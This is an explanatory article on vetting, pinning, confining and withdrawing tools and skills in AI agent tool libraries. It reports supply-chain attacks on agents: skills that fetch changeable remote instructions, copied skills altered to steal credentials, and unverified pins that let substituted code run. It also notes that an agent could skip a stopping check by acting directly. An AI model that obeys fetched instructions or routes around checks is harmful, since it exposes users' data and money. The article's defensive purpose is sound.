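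According to the researchers, a strong model makes fewer mistakes, so the advice made for it leaves out steps that a weaker model needs. This may matter less for code, since a function carries out the same steps whichever model calls it. But a tool's entry also gives written guidance, and a strong author model could easily leave out a step it would do without being told, such as converting minutes to hours.

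A library should test each tool with each model that will call it. The checker can give the calling model 30 ordinary requests in plain language and compare the inputs it passes with the right ones. If the requests resemble real ones, 30 correct calls rule out a misuse rate above 9.5% at 95% confidence. A good result with one calling model doesn't show that another will use the tool correctly. GPT-4, for example, misused the bracket function more often than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

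An average gain can also hide new mistakes. On one set of problems about airline rules, He and Yang's method and an older one, ExpeL, each corrected 24 wrong answers. But ExpeL's advice also led the model to get 8 problems wrong that it had previously got right, while He and Yang's method caused no such errors. Before approving a tool for a new calling model, the checker should look for tasks that the model gets right without the tool but wrong with it.

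### An approval rule based on possible harm

He and Yang recommend isolation, restricted permissions and human approval of consequential actions for agents that run code. One way to apply this advice is to sort tools by the most harmful thing their access would let them do:

| What the tool can do | Checks before approval | Who writes the tests | Does a person sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate from its inputs | Static checks, hidden tests, and property checks on many inputs | A different model, from the specification | No |
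| Read stored data | Also a comparison of the data before and after, and a log of what the tool reads | A different model, with a person confirming some expected answers | Once, for the data it may read |
| Change stored data | Also hostile inputs, repeated and interrupted runs, and a test of the rollback | A different model, with a person approving the list of permitted changes | For each version |
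| Act on outside systems | Also trials against a stand-in for the service, then supervised trials on the real one | A person and a different model | For each version and each consequential action |

Every tool should also pass the test with its calling model, and run with the least access that lets it work.

The meeting function belongs in the top row. It needs no files or network, so a sandbox can deny it both, and the only harm it can do is to return a wrong answer. The number of tests should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. After 200 passes, the failure rate could still be 1.5%, or 150 wrong answers in 10,000 calls. That may be acceptable for meetings, which people can move, but not for doses of medicine. A calculation that determines a payment or a medical treatment needs the checks for that action, even if the code only does arithmetic.

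A tool that only reads data can still reveal it to someone who shouldn't have it. For example, a tool that counts late deliveries needs the delivery times but not the customers' names. A person should decide which data a tool may read, because that is a policy question that tests can't settle. Permission to read customer data shouldn't extend to medical records.

The person who approves a tool that changes data should see the permitted changes next to the changes the tool actually made in trial runs, because an overwritten file is easier to spot there than in the code.

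Actions in outside systems need the most caution because many cannot be undone. A new invoicing tool could first send invoices only to the company's own address. Once it is approved, a person might still approve every payment above a limit. A daily cap limits the damage from smaller payments. If software allows at most 20 of these a day, of up to $50 each, the tool can wrongly spend at most $1,000 a day on them.

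A tool's row depends on its access, not its description. Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plug-in runs with all of the user's permissions and outside a sandbox. A calculator installed that way could send email, so it belongs in the bottom row until someone restricts its access.

A tool can also gain access indirectly. Red Hat points out that a skill may use a command that calls a script that contacts a server, even though the user agreed only to install the plug-in. A tool that calls other tools needs at least the checks required for the most powerful tool it can reach.

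### Approving automatically or relying on confinement

The best argument for automatic approval is cost. Suppose a programmer's review of a tool costs $30, and each reuse saves 10 cents. The tool has to be reused 300 times to recover that cost, and many tools will never be reused that often.

Human review may not add much. Few people would notice that a function uses the circumcircle where it needs the smallest enclosing circle, but one well-chosen test would reveal the error.

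However, automatic checks can miss a misunderstanding that appears in both the specification and the tests. Automatic approval is therefore most suitable when wrong results are easy to notice and correct, which is why the rule above allows it only for calculations without serious consequences.

Some developers may prefer to rely mainly on confinement. A sandbox with no network access and only a copy of the data limits the harm any code can do, including malicious code, and it does so even if nobody knows what the code's correct output is. This can be enough for a script that runs once, if whoever asked for the result can check it.

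Confinement is much less adequate for a tool that runs thousands of times. It doesn't prevent the tool from returning a wrong count, and a manager who reads that no deliveries were late will act on that number outside the sandbox. It also can't contain a tool whose purpose is to send payments. A library should confine every tool, but that only reduces the need for evidence about side effects, and the library still needs evidence that the results are right.

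### Why an approval lapses

An approval applies to one version of a tool, used with particular packages and kinds of input. It can become invalid even if nobody edits the tool. The tar function shown earlier becomes unsafe if someone moves it from Python 3.14 to a standard copy of 3.13. A package update can also make a tool unsafe. Red Hat found no check on updates in the plug-in system it examined, so anyone who reinstalled a plug-in got the developer's latest version.

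New tools can break old ones. If two tools share a helper function, a change that suits one may cause errors in the other. New tools can also make it harder to choose the right one. When Guo and colleagues left out the step that merges similar functions, their household library had 43 tools instead of 5. GPT-4o's success rate was 53.0% with this library, compared with 96.3% with no tools.

The paper attributes much of the drop to overlapping tools, because the agent often called the wrong variant, but individual functions may also have been worse without the merging step. Even so, whenever maintainers add a tool to a library, they should rerun a sample of older tasks and let the calling model choose from the whole library. EvolveTool-Bench's library score already includes this kind of check.

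An approved tool may also depend on a web page that someone else can change. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a skill that contained no malicious code but sent agents to a web page for further instructions. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that scanners including those from Cisco and NVIDIA found the skill safe. AIR then changed the instructions on the page. The new ones only collected users' email addresses, but could have been harmful.

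AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but the figure is its own and the firm sells security products. The weakness doesn't depend on that number. As Hoppe explains in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026), the linked page can change between the time a skill is reviewed and the time it runs.

This can happen even when the skill's author is honest. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on web addresses that skill authors had used as stand-ins for real ones. The addresses appeared in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub, and they redirected some visitors to scams.

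Attackers can change the skill itself too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign in which attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords and keys. One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times, although a download doesn't mean that anyone ran the harmful version.

### Making sure the approved version runs

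The usual protection against unwanted updates is to pin a tool, which means specifying the exact version to install. A pin works only if the software also checks that it received that version. In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents requested the pinned version of a plug-in but didn't verify that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plug-in's source could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

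The Next Web's *A single git trick beat the safety lock* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google decided not to because it was retiring its agent. The fix is to compare the installed code with the pin and stop if they differ. Marketplaces can't do this for the agent, so AIR's *Plugin4Shell* advises users to update the agent itself.

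A tool library can avoid the same mistake by checking the files immediately before each run:

1. Copy the tool and everything it needs into a new folder, and make the folder read-only.
2. Compute the SHA-256 fingerprint of every file in it.
3. Compare the fingerprints with those recorded at approval. Treat a missing or additional file as a difference.
4. Run the tool from that folder if everything matches, and stop if anything differs.

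The software must check the same copy that it runs, because otherwise someone could change the copy that runs and leave the checked copy intact. The approved fingerprints must also be stored where neither the tool nor the author model can write.

Packages need the same protection. With its `--require-hashes` option, Python's installer pip refuses any package whose fingerprint isn't on a list. But a library fixed at one version keeps its known security flaws, such as the one in Python's tar filter. Updates should first be installed in a test copy, and all the tests rerun, before the new fingerprints are recorded. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends turning off automatic updates wherever an agent doesn't fully verify them.

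Fingerprints would not have detected the change to AIR's skill, because the skill's own files stayed the same. To prevent such changes, a library can store a copy of any linked instructions with the tool and block the tool from fetching others. Some tools need live data, such as exchange rates. The software around them should accept a reply only if it has the expected form, such as a number within a plausible range, and never treat it as code or instructions.

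A new version of a tool should pass every test that the old one passed. He and Yang apply this rule to written skills. After one skill had gradually grown to cover five cases, their system tried three times to extend it to a sixth. Each attempt failed on at least one of the six, so the system kept the five-case version. He and Yang caution that such tests cover only the cases already seen and don't defend against attackers.

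### Checks on every call

The software that runs a tool can inspect each request before passing it on, and then inspect the answer. This function does both for the meeting tool:

```python
def checked_first_meeting(a, b, length):
    """Check a request, run first_meeting and check its answer."""
    if length <= 0:
        raise ValueError("length must be more than zero")
    for slots in (a, b):
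        if list(slots) != sorted(slots):
            raise ValueError("list the free times in time order")
    start = first_meeting(a, b, length)
    if start is not None:
        for slots in (a, b):
            if not any(s <= start and start + length <= e
                       for s, e in slots):
                raise RuntimeError("someone is not free at this time")
    return start
```

If Ana's free times are in reverse order, as in the earlier example, the check on the answer would still accept the wrong result. The check on the inputs prevents this by rejecting the reversed list, and its error message gives the calling model enough information to sort the times and try again.

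Input checks can't catch everything. If a tool is written for delays in hours but receives them in minutes, the input is still a valid list of numbers, so software can only look for signs of a mistake, such as an average delay of 300 hours.

For a tool that acts in several steps, the software can predict the result of each step and stop when the real result differs. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar games this way. The agent writes a Python program that predicts how the game will respond. Separate software carries out the agent's plan one move at a time, comparing the predicted screen with the real one. It stops at the first difference and saves the details so the agent can correct its program.

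With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 games. That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the stopping rule contributed. The agent could bypass the rule by sending moves directly to the game, and only an instruction in its prompt discouraged this. In a tool library, the calling model should have access only to the checked route.

The prediction can be as simple as "cancelling order 42 should change the status of one order." If the database reports that two orders would change, the software can roll back the transaction and stop before the next step. A wrong prediction can also stop a tool that works, but that does less harm than a series of wrong changes.

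### Withdrawing a tool

A library needs a rule for when to stop offering a tool. SkillMentor deletes a skill if models succeed at fewer than 5% of the tasks in which they retrieve it. That is a low threshold even for written advice, which a model can ignore. It would be far too low for code, because a script that worked on only 6% of calls would stay in the library.

A better threshold is based on the failure rate at which the library approved the tool. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of three or more failures in 50 calls is about 1.4%. Three failures in the first 50 calls are therefore a good reason to suspend the tool and investigate. For a tool that makes payments, one confirmed failure should be enough.

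These counts include only the failures that someone notices. To find silent errors, whoever runs the library can regularly take a random sample of real calls and check the answers another way, for example by having a stronger model work them out without the tool. If 100 sampled answers are all correct, the tool's failure rate over the sampled period is unlikely to be above about 3%.

Withdrawing a tool works best when every call goes through the library, because the library can then block the tool everywhere at once. Public skills are harder to withdraw because users have their own copies. In late September 2026, three months after news of AIR's demonstration, Hoppe still described the attack as live.

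The library should also look for the same mistake in other tools that share code with the faulty one or were written by the same model. Blocking the tool doesn't correct its earlier answers, so the library also needs a log of each call with the tool's version, inputs and output. If `count_late` has been receiving minutes since March, the log shows which reports contain a wrong count and has the data needed to recalculate them.
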